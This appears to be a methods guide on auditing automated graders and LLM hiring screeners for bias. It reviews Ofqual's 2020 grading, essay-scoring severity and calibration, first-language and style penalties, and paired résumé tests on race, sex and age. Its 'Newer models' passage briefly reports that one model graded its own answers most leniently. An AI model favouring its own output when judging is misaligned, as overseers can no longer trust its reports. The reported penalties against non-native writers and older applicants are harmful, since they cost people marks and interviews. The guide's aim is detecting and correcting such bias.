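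Her own work affected the result only through her place in the ranking and, slightly, through the class's average in earlier exams. For most pupils, the teacher's grade did not count.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor basis for prediction. It used a measure of class size that combined the 2020 entry with earlier years. At five pupils or fewer it relied on teachers' grades, and between five and 15 it mixed the two methods. In the 2019 data, 18.5% of A-level entries came from classes of 15 or fewer by this measure. Ofqual knew that this would favour some pupils. When it simulated teachers giving 30% of pupils one grade too many, the share of A*s rose by 7.8 percentage points in Latin and 12.8 in Classical Greek, compared with 0.57 across all A levels. Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady, but decided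 that this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Whether a pupil received her teacher's optimistic grade therefore depended on class size, which had nothing to do with her knowledge. This probably helps to explain why smaller independent schools did so well.

Ofqual tested its method for bias beforehand and found very little. It predicted the 2019 results from earlier years and checked whether the errors were related to each school's make-up. The largest effect was in GCSE history, an exam taken at 16. Where the share of White pupils eligible for free school meals was 10 percentage points higher, the method overpredicted the share of pupils reaching grade 4 by 1.6 points. A later analysis of the 2020 grades found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

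Those tests were reasonable, but they could not test the main complaint. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) explains that the regulators checked whether gaps between groups had widened and found that they had not. A method based on past results will tend to reproduce past gaps, so it should pass that check. And if it gives one pupil a grade too low and a classmate a grade too high, the school's average is still right. Ofqual's accuracy figures had a similar weakness, because they assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly. Once Ofqual left out the smallest entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

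About 3.6% of the calculated grades differed from the teacher's by two grades or more. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers public concern about such cases predictable and notes that staff reviewed few individual results before release. According to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), the authorities decided on 17 August, days after the results came out, to award teachers' grades instead. Pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

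Ofqual had a real argument for adjusting the grades, since teachers at some schools were more optimistic than those at others, and accepting their grades would have rewarded pupils whose teachers were generous. But a teacher's estimate was at least about the individual pupil. For each input to a system, an assessor should ask whether it describes the person being scored or other, similar people. If it describes other people, the assessor should look separately at the individuals least like them, such as strong pupils at schools with weak records.

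### Counting the examples

The assessor first counts the marked papers for each group at each score level, separately for the training and test data, which takes an afternoon. A group may have many papers in total but very few at one level. For example, 200 papers by English learners might include only seven that earned the top mark. If three of those seven are in the test set, misclassifying one of them gives a miss rate of 33%.

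To estimate a miss rate of around 20% to within 10 percentage points, she needs about 60 top papers by learners. At the rates in the California data, she would have to draw about 11,000 papers at random from all pupils to find that many, but only about 1,600 if she drew from learners alone. The exam board should therefore choose the extra papers by group.

Whoever checks the training data should also count the answers in the middle of the scale. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that language models did worst on half-right answers, and warn that this may be unfair to pupils whose understanding is still developing. The training data also needs examples from each ability group. Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained scoring engines on German essays from pupils in a skewed range of ability. They found no bias, but accuracy was very low for pupils outside the training set, which a check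 for bias alone would have missed.

The number of papers needed depends on the question. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024), on an international reading test, found that automatic scoring did worse where the language of pupils' answers varied more. A group whose members write in many different ways will probably need more examples than one whose members write alike.

### Predicting the group from the inputs

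Next, the assessor trains a second model to predict each person's group from the inputs to the first model. If it does no better than guessing, the inputs probably carry little information about the group. Kappa is a better measure of its performance than accuracy, since kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When 14% of pupils are English learners, a model that never predicts "learner" is still right 86% of the time.

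In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) ran this check on a scoring engine built from the language model XLNet. They trained the engine on American pupils' persuasive essays, then froze it and tried to predict each writer's group from the numbers it had computed for scoring. For nearly all essay topics, kappa was 0.4 or less for sex, race, family income, disability and English-learner status. The exception was an essay on distance learning, for which kappa reached 0.75 for English-learner status. Models trained to predict the group directly from the text did better, particularly for income and English-learner status, so the text contained more information about the group than the scoring engine appeared to retain.

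A high kappa is a reason to investigate further, but Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that the engine may hold information about the group without using it to score. Groups also differ in their average marks, so a model can predict the group partly from the quality of the essay. Repeating the check among essays with the same human mark removes most of that effect. The assessor can then remove the inputs that best predict the group, retrain the engine and see whose scores change.

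### Comparing errors at equal human scores

The last check compares the engine's errors across groups for people who received the same mark from human readers. Kwako and Ormerod did this with 10,356 test essays by weighting the groups so that each had the same distribution of human scores. On average, the engine scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys with the same human score, and Black pupils 0.07 lower than White pupils. English learners and poorer pupils each scored 0.10 lower than their comparison groups, but those differences were not statistically significant. No difference was significant on any single topic, so an assessor with essays on only one topic would not have found a significant difference.

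Kwako and Ormerod conclude that the engine slightly magnified the differences in human marks. Part of the effect may come from random error in those marks, as in the earlier example of two schools. If both groups' marks have the same spread and reliability, the gap that a perfectly accurate engine would show is

expected gap = (1 − reliability of the human marks) × difference between the groups' average marks.

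Two readers of these essays agreed with a kappa of 0.745. If that is the reliability of the marks, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between Black and White pupils' average marks could produce the gap of 0.07. If the final marks drew on both readings, their reliability would be nearer 0.85, and the same gap would require a difference of about half a standard deviation.

The assessor should therefore have two readers mark a sample independently, estimate the reliability and subtract the expected gap from the one she finds. If a clear gap remains, she should read the papers on which the engine and the readers disagree most, starting with good answers by the group that lost marks. She may find that the engine missed correct science in unfamiliar wording, which more examples could help to fix, or that the readers overlooked a mistake.

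## Testing language models that grade written work

An assessor checking an engine trained on marked papers can count those papers and look for missing groups. A general language model such as GPT or Claude has no set of marked papers to count, and the assessor usually can't inspect its training text, so she has to judge the model by the marks it gives.

### How a prompted model arrives at a mark

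A teacher or exam board writes a prompt with instructions, the rubric, the scale and the essay. Some prompts also include a few essays with their correct marks. A prompt without such examples is called zero-shot. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one, so if "3" has a probability of 60% and "2" has 30%, it will usually answer "3". A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely answer.

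Training on marked papers pulls an engine's average mark towards the readers' average, but it doesn't ensure that the model's 3 matches the exam board's 3. A prompted model can put essays in roughly the right order while marking them all too low. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Wang and others gave 4,315 essays to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The models ranked the essays much as human readers did but generally gave lower marks, and the GPT models gave the lowest.

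*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies of how closely the models' marks agree with human marks, and found that most values of kappa or correlation lay between 0.30 and 0.80. A model with much higher agreement can still be biased. Suppose two groups of equal size take an exam with a cut score of 60. In both groups, the marks the essays deserve follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. A model marks the first group perfectly and takes three points off every essay in the second.

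| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from the model | 65 | 62 |
| Average's distance above the cut, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pass rate | 69% | 58% |

About 11 in every 100 pupils in the second group fail when they should have passed. The correlation between the model's marks and the deserved marks is still 0.99 across all pupils, because three points is small compared with the spread of marks within each group. The selection-rate ratio of 0.84 also looks acceptable. The standardized mean difference for the second group is −0.3, twice the usual limit, so this measure does reveal the problem.

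### Twelve models marking the same essays

Severity is a grader's tendency to mark everyone low or high compared with a reference. Sunkavalli (2026) measured it in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit released that August, and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays by American pupils. Each model marked each essay three times. The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays.

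| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
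| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest model gave marks 219 points apart on the same essays. An exam board choosing a model by correlation could not distinguish Llama 4 Maverick from Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their average marks differed by 149 points.

The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data doesn't include any information about who marked each one. This makes it uncertain how harsh any model is by the official standard, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human marks. Two trained readers marked each of the English essays, and their average marks differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. A range across 11 models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared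 standard deviations and found that the models' was 8 to 15 times as large as the readers'.

A model's severity also depends on the task. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the ranking of the models from lenient to harsh on the Portuguese essays, but changed it considerably on the English ones. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Random error in the human marks accounts for some of this, because the top fifth includes essays that the readers overrated. To check for this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one reader's marks and compared the models' marks with the other reader's. The models still marked within a narrower range on two of the four sets of essays, but the narrowing disappeared on one and reversed on the last, so an exam board has to look for it in its own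 data.

Marking an essay several times and averaging the results does not correct a model that marks too harshly. If each mark is 189 points too low, the average will be too. Nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80, a common standard for consistency, after one marking, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best model's marks were further from the human marks than the two readers' marks were from each other.

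Several of the audit's hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which models ranked highest on kappa. Some pairs swapped places, but by no more than chance could produce, though the test could have detected only large swaps. Another hypothesis was that a new version would change a model's severity but not its agreement with human marks. Agreement clearly changed in four of five comparisons. A change in agreement can therefore serve as a warning, though it doesn't show how far the marks have moved.

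It is less clear how models compare with trained readers on halo, the tendency of a grader's overall impression to affect the marks for separate qualities. Halo could let a dislike of someone's grammar lower the mark for content. The planned comparison suggested that the models were at least as prone to it as trained readers, but the models and the readers had marked different essays. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two readers. In a test of six cheaper models, asking for each quality in a separate request roughly halved halo.

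### When severity becomes unfair

If one version of a model marks every essay, and the school uses only the rank order, equal harshness does no harm. It becomes unfair when different versions mark pupils who are competing with one another. Sunkavalli measured five changes of version:

| Change of version | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
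| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give an essay 133 points less than version 4.5 would give an equally good one. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between autumn and spring would think its pupils' writing had got worse. Schools can't always keep the old version, since Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli midway through the study. All the models ran on one hosting service, so changes in the service may have contributed to the shifts.

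Severity also matters when the cut score is fixed. With a cut of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human mark but failed on Nova Lite's. Taking the same number of points off everyone can also affect groups unequally. Suppose the cut is 60 and a model takes three points off every pupil in two groups, whose deserved marks average 65 and 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The first group's pass rate falls from 69% to 58% and the second's from 50% to 38%, so the selection-rate ratio drops from 0.72 to 0.66.

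A grading model may also be stricter in some languages than in others, which is a problem for exams offered in several languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested models as judges of AI-written answers in 23 languages and found that the models were usually most lenient in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew and strict in English. With one threshold for all languages, the gap in acceptance rates was 14 to 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3 32B. The pattern may not be the same for pupils' answers, but an exam board should check how strictly a model grades in each language.

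### Calibrating on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed sample of essays that trained people have scored. The simplest way to use it is to shift every mark by the average difference:

calibrated mark = model's mark + (readers' average − model's average),

with both averages taken over the anchor essays. A method called linear equating also corrects the spread:

calibrated mark = readers' average + (readers' standard deviation / model's standard deviation) × (model's mark − model's average).

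Suppose the readers' marks average 600 with a standard deviation of 180, and the model's average 450 with a standard deviation of 120. If the model gives an essay 510, the first method changes the mark to 510 + 150, or 660, and the second changes it to 600 + 1.5 × 60, or 690.

Sunkavalli tested calibration on essays that were not in the anchor set. These tests were not part of the registered plan. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) against the human marks, averaged over the models.

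| Calibration | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average shift | 10 | 167 |
| Average shift | 30 | 162 |
| Average shift | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |

Thirty essays are enough to get nearly all the benefit of the average shift. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about individual essays, which neither method can remove. Calibrating Nova Lite on 100 essays reduced the share of all essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Some of these errors may be the human markers' own, but putting about a quarter of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark is still a poor result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

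Calibration worked better on version changes. With 100 anchor essays for each version, it reduced the 133-point fall between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average, though a single calibration could be off by up to about 13 points.

A single calibration for everyone does little to reduce a difference between groups. In the example where the model took three points off the second group only, its marks are 1.5 points too low on average, so calibration adds 1.5 points to everyone's mark. The pass rates become 74% and 64%, and the gap narrows only from 11.2 percentage points to 10.5.

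### First language

Sunkavalli's essays came without information about their writers, so the audit could not test for group effects. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested for them on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The set had 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages, and readers at ETS had rated every essay low, medium or high. The grader was Gemma 3 27B, a language model that Gayed trained further on 480 marked essays, so the results may not carry over to a model that relies on a prompt alone.

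Within each ETS rating band (low, medium and high), the model gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale of 0 to 5, the difference was largest among medium-rated essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high-rated essays and 0.21 among low-rated ones. Among essays that ETS had rated high, the model also gave a high rating to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The mix of training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

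Each band covers several marks (the medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5), and the public data doesn't include the readers' exact marks. ETS rated 61% of German speakers' essays high but 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so the German speakers' medium-band essays were probably nearer the top of the band. Some of the gap in the model's scores may therefore reflect real differences in quality.

By a rough calculation, if the readers' marks in each of the two sets of languages follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies a real gap of about 0.09 points within the medium band. Random error in the readers' marks would widen the gap shown by a perfectly accurate grader to about 0.17 if the marks have a reliability of 0.8. The model's gap was 0.33, so about half of it remains unexplained on these assumptions. Researchers can use the three bands to show that the model's marks differ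 by first language among essays with the same broad rating, but not that it gave two equally good essays different marks. Gayed says they would need the exact marks or a second human rating to show that.

Other results are mixed. Gayed cites work by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained on TOEFL essays marked all four language groups too generously, German speakers most of all. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) cites Yancey and others, who tested GPT-4 and found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

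Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can infer a writer's gender and language background from an essay, and whether this affects the mark. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and marked the essay. The 5,592 essays came from American pupils in grades 6 to 12. GPT-4o answered "uncertain" on gender for about 92% of essays and was right on about 92% of the rest. It nearly always gave a definite answer on language background and was right 82% of the time on average.

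That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 90% of the pupils were native speakers. Always answering "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o on five of the six essay topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time. This was also the topic on which Kwako and Ormerod's trained engine held the most information about English-learner status.

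When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its marks differed from human marks by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. When it had not guessed correctly, its marks were slightly closer to human marks for non-native speakers. Gender made little difference. Yang and colleagues connect the larger errors with the model's ability to recognise non-native writers, but unusual grammar could have caused both the correct guess and the marking error. The 0.21-point gap measures the size of the errors, not whether the marks were too low. Each topic except distance learning also had only 26 to 60 non-native writers. A paired test that kept the essay the same and changed only what the prompt said about the writer would show whether the label itself affects the mark.

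### Grammar, style and padding

Separate marks for each quality of an essay can locate a problem more precisely than a single overall mark. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave zero-shot prompts to three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS. One of the essay collections they used held 6,482 essays by English learners, with human marks from 1 to 5 for each of six qualities. Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the human marks overall. With a short prompt, it marked cohesion 0.12 points lower than people did, but grammar and writing conventions more than a point lower.

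Grammar is part of what that assessment measures, so the model's marking is severe but not based on something irrelevant. In a science exam, marking grammar the same way could take marks from pupils who know the science. All the writers were English learners, so the data can't show whether the marking would be equally harsh for native speakers. Kucia and colleagues suggest that models may apply an idealised native-speaker standard when the prompt doesn't describe the writers.

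The length of the prompt had no consistent effect. Replacing a bare scale with the full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 on American essays with a single overall mark. On the learners' essays, giving the full rubric for all six qualities lowered the model's kappa from 0.32 to 0.24.

Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to show that a model's average offset isn't zero. Five were usually enough for the learners' essays, but one part of the data required 1,460 for Llama 3.1 70B's overall marks with the full rubric, because the offset was so small. They recommend using small human-marked samples to estimate and correct offsets, but measuring an offset takes more essays than detecting it. If errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average offset can be estimated only to within about 0.9 points from five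 essays, and to within 0.2 from 50.

Developers sometimes try to prevent a style penalty by forbidding it in the prompt. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by rewriting 20 essays with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They instructed the models not to penalise any of these. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B still took off 1.9 points for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.2 and 0.9. Answers in mathematics and programming lost little. The researchers assigned one human mark per question rather than one per version, so part of the loss could reflect arguments weakened by the rewriting. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but the instruction clearly can't be relied on to prevent it.

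In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) got a more encouraging result from a different kind of system. In their test, students describe how they would handle a situation such as a quarrel between two project leaders. GPT-5-series models identify particular features in the response, such as ways to resolve the conflict, and a regression formula fitted to human ratings turns those features into a mark from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 responses and marked them again.

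| Change to the response | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

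Padding barely raised scores, and spelling mattered little until the text was barely legible. The simplest wording lowered scores by 0.22 points, but those versions were also shorter (42 words on average against 54), so they may have lost some content. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test, and random typing errors are a poor substitute for dialect or second-language grammar, which they did not test. Style may affect the mark less when a model looks for specific features than when it makes one overall judgement. The newer models may also be better at ignoring style, and neither experiment can separate these explanations.

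### Newer models

More recent models still differ in severity. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra marked AI systems' answers to 20 laboratory tasks using the same prompt. They gave identical marks 81% of the time, but Claude Opus 5 was more lenient, with an average mark of 0.47 against GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.41. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 5's own answers. Because these were not pupils' essays, the result is weak evidence of how much the two models would differ in a school.

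*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a university can't rely on another's test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a sensible set-up for grading with a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers made a separate request for each of five qualities and for the overall mark, and each request included two marked essays that the human graders had also seen in training. Separate requests should limit halo effects, but two examples in a prompt don't replace measuring severity on an anchor set. None of this work on newer models compares groups of writers.

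### The test, step by step

1. Fix the model version, prompt, rubric, examples and temperature. Write down the construct, the cut score, the groups to compare and the size of difference that would count as a problem.

2. Have two trained readers independently mark a sample that covers the whole scale and includes enough essays near the cut. Thirty to 100 essays are enough to estimate overall severity, but comparing groups takes far more. If errors after calibration are about 160 points in 1,000, as in Sunkavalli's audit, reliably detecting a 30-point difference between two groups takes about 450 essays from each.

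3. Run the model on every essay two or three times, with a separate request for each quality. The human marking will probably cost more than this, since Sunkavalli paid only about $460 for more than 110,000 requests.

4. Compare the model's average with the readers' average, first overall and then at each level of quality. Count the essays that fall on the wrong side of the cut.

5. Compare groups at the same human mark, and allow for random error in the readers' marks before blaming the model.

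6. Run paired tests. Rewrite some essays with different grammar, dialect, formality or length while keeping the content the same, and have readers who don't know the purpose confirm that the versions deserve equal marks.

7. Calibrate on part of the sample and test on the rest. Report wrong passes and wrong fails for each group as well as the overall error.

8. Mark the anchor set again on a schedule and whenever the provider announces a change. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version shifts, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. If the marks have moved, stop using the model until it has a new calibration.

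## Testing language models that screen job applicants

Employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A paired test doesn't need this information, because two applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group should get the same answer, whatever it is.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of the main experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago. About 9.7% of the résumés with distinctively White names got a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent some 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer and type of job.

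Gao and colleagues put language models in the employer's place. They matched fictitious candidates to 6,006 real entry-level job postings and asked 14 models, one candidate at a time, whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a Black or a White name. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did, so

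gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

A paired test has to be large because only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. If a model's answers differed within pairs as often as GPT-3.5's did, an employer would need about 4,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. With 500 pairs, the employer could reliably detect only gaps of about three points or more.

### Design choices that affect the result

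Tests usually signal race and sex through names, but names carry other information too. When *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave two models Hispanic names with no application attached, the models judged them foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and White names. A low score for a Hispanic name might therefore be a reaction to the applicant's presumed immigrant background. More generally, the choice of cue can change a test's conclusions about bias, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports. An investigator should at least ask the model which group it infers from each name, and use many names for each group.

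Comparing named résumés with nameless ones is also risky. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower under both men's and women's names than with no name at all, while a Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher under both. Adding a name changed the score for both genders, so testers have to compare the groups with each other.

If the model sees several applicants together, their order matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four applicants at a time. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about 0.11 of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the difference could be due to chance. The usual remedy is to put every group in every position equally often.

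A model's choice between two applicants can also depend on who else is being considered. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two nurses. The first had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had the reverse. The models were more likely to choose the first when the options included a third nurse with less experience than the first in both areas, with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care. Rating applicants one at a time avoids this effect.

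Showing a model nearly identical applications side by side reveals very little about bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, but they also did so when the four versions differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the four applications varied in quality, so the test is worth running only in this disguised form.

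An investigator who varies the applications must balance their quality across groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up tests, the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 out of 5 at baseline against 3.39 for those with White names. This difference produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, which shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

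Finally, the same percentage-point gap gives a lower selection-rate ratio when fewer people pass. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of 3.2 points gave a ratio of 0.67, far below four-fifths. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of almost the same size in the other direction, but the ratio was about 0.93 because the model passed 42% of candidates. GPT-3.5 passed 91%, so it screened out very few. An employer that interviews 5% of applicants should ask the model for ratings and measure the gap at the cutoff that lets 5% through.

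### Conflicting findings on race and sex

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested text-embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. Document length and how common the names were also affected which résumés the software selected.

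*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. Each application had eight versions with different names, pronouns and titles. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones, though the differences were smaller for the two Mistral models.

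In Gao and colleagues' panel, GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 other models significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 other models tested for sex bias favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and found almost no evidence of bias. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and sex, across hiring, lending and medical triage, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which could be chance. They could also rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place in the hiring rankings. Their applications came from AgentFairBench, which had reported that White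 men's names scored lowest in every result that survived its checks. AgentFairBench had also named this as the finding that a replication was most likely to overturn.

Other results don't show a simple reversal of older biases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one experiment in which models writing hiring emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names.

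### Testing the explanations

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge collection of documents, then post-train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers they want. On this account, GPT-3.5 reproduced the prejudices in its training documents, and later post-training overcorrected for them. The evidence is thin, because GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 in the panel. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities.

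*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests the effect of post-training more directly by comparing ten open models before and after it. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black applicants relative to White applicants by 1.5 points on average, but almost all of the increase came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Women already had a 2.0-point advantage over men in the base models, and post-training added 1.1 points. Post-training thus accounts for about a third of the preference for women and has no consistent effect on the gap between Black and White applicants.

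The wording of prompts explains less than one might expect. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompts four ways, added an instruction to follow federal discrimination guidance, and changed the job's location to a mostly White district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities. Rewording also made no detectable difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test. They were checking an earlier result on charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them together. They found no such reversal in hiring.

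The remaining possible explanation is the task itself, but the evidence can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the studies. Gaebler and colleagues used full application files, while most of the others used short invented profiles, but the models and pass rates also differed. When Gaebler and colleagues cut their files down to résumés alone, the pattern stayed the same, so less detailed applications don't explain everything.

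| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Text-embedding models | Find résumés closest to a job description | Black men did worse |
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and 4, four Claude models up to Claude 3 Sonnet, two Mistral models | Rate real applications | Women and minorities |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to GLM-5.1 | Answer yes or no on a short profile | White and male names with GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, with the rest |
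| Bone and colleagues | Ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters | Choose between two short profiles | Women and Black applicants, slightly; younger applicants |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | Rate, accept or rank short applications | No reliable difference |

None of these experiments tested a commercial screening product, such as the Workday software now being challenged in US courts. An employer can't infer the direction of its own system's bias from the table, so it has to test the model, prompt and cutoff it uses.

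### Age

Bone and colleagues found a more consistent pattern for age. Using data on real vacancies and careers, they generated ten contests in each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each contest had a vacancy and two short profiles listing a name, current job title, degree, school, graduation year and skills. They produced eight versions of one of the two profiles in each contest, covering every combination of Black or White, male or female, and younger (22 to 35) or older (45 to 58), with graduation year signalling age. Each model chose between the applicants 20 times for each version of the profile, with the altered profile first in half the trials. Each base model made 121,600 choices in total, as did its post-trained counterpart.

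Older applicants' callback rate was 2.1 points lower than younger applicants' in the base models and 5.7 points lower after post-training, a shift of 3.6 points. The shift was in the same direction in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the gap ranged from 1.2 points for Qwen 3.5 to 12.7 for GLM 4.

For one model, Olmo 3, the developer has published versions from several stages of training. Its age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and barely changed afterwards. The model's matching of applicants' skills to the vacancy also improved most during that stage. Evidence from one model is limited, but it suggests that developers should look first at supervised fine-tuning.

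The profiles gave no career history beyond the current title. An older applicant with the same title as a younger one may seem to have been promoted more slowly, which could explain part of the penalty. The penalty is still harmful, since real résumés also show graduation dates, but a test with full job histories might find a larger or smaller one.

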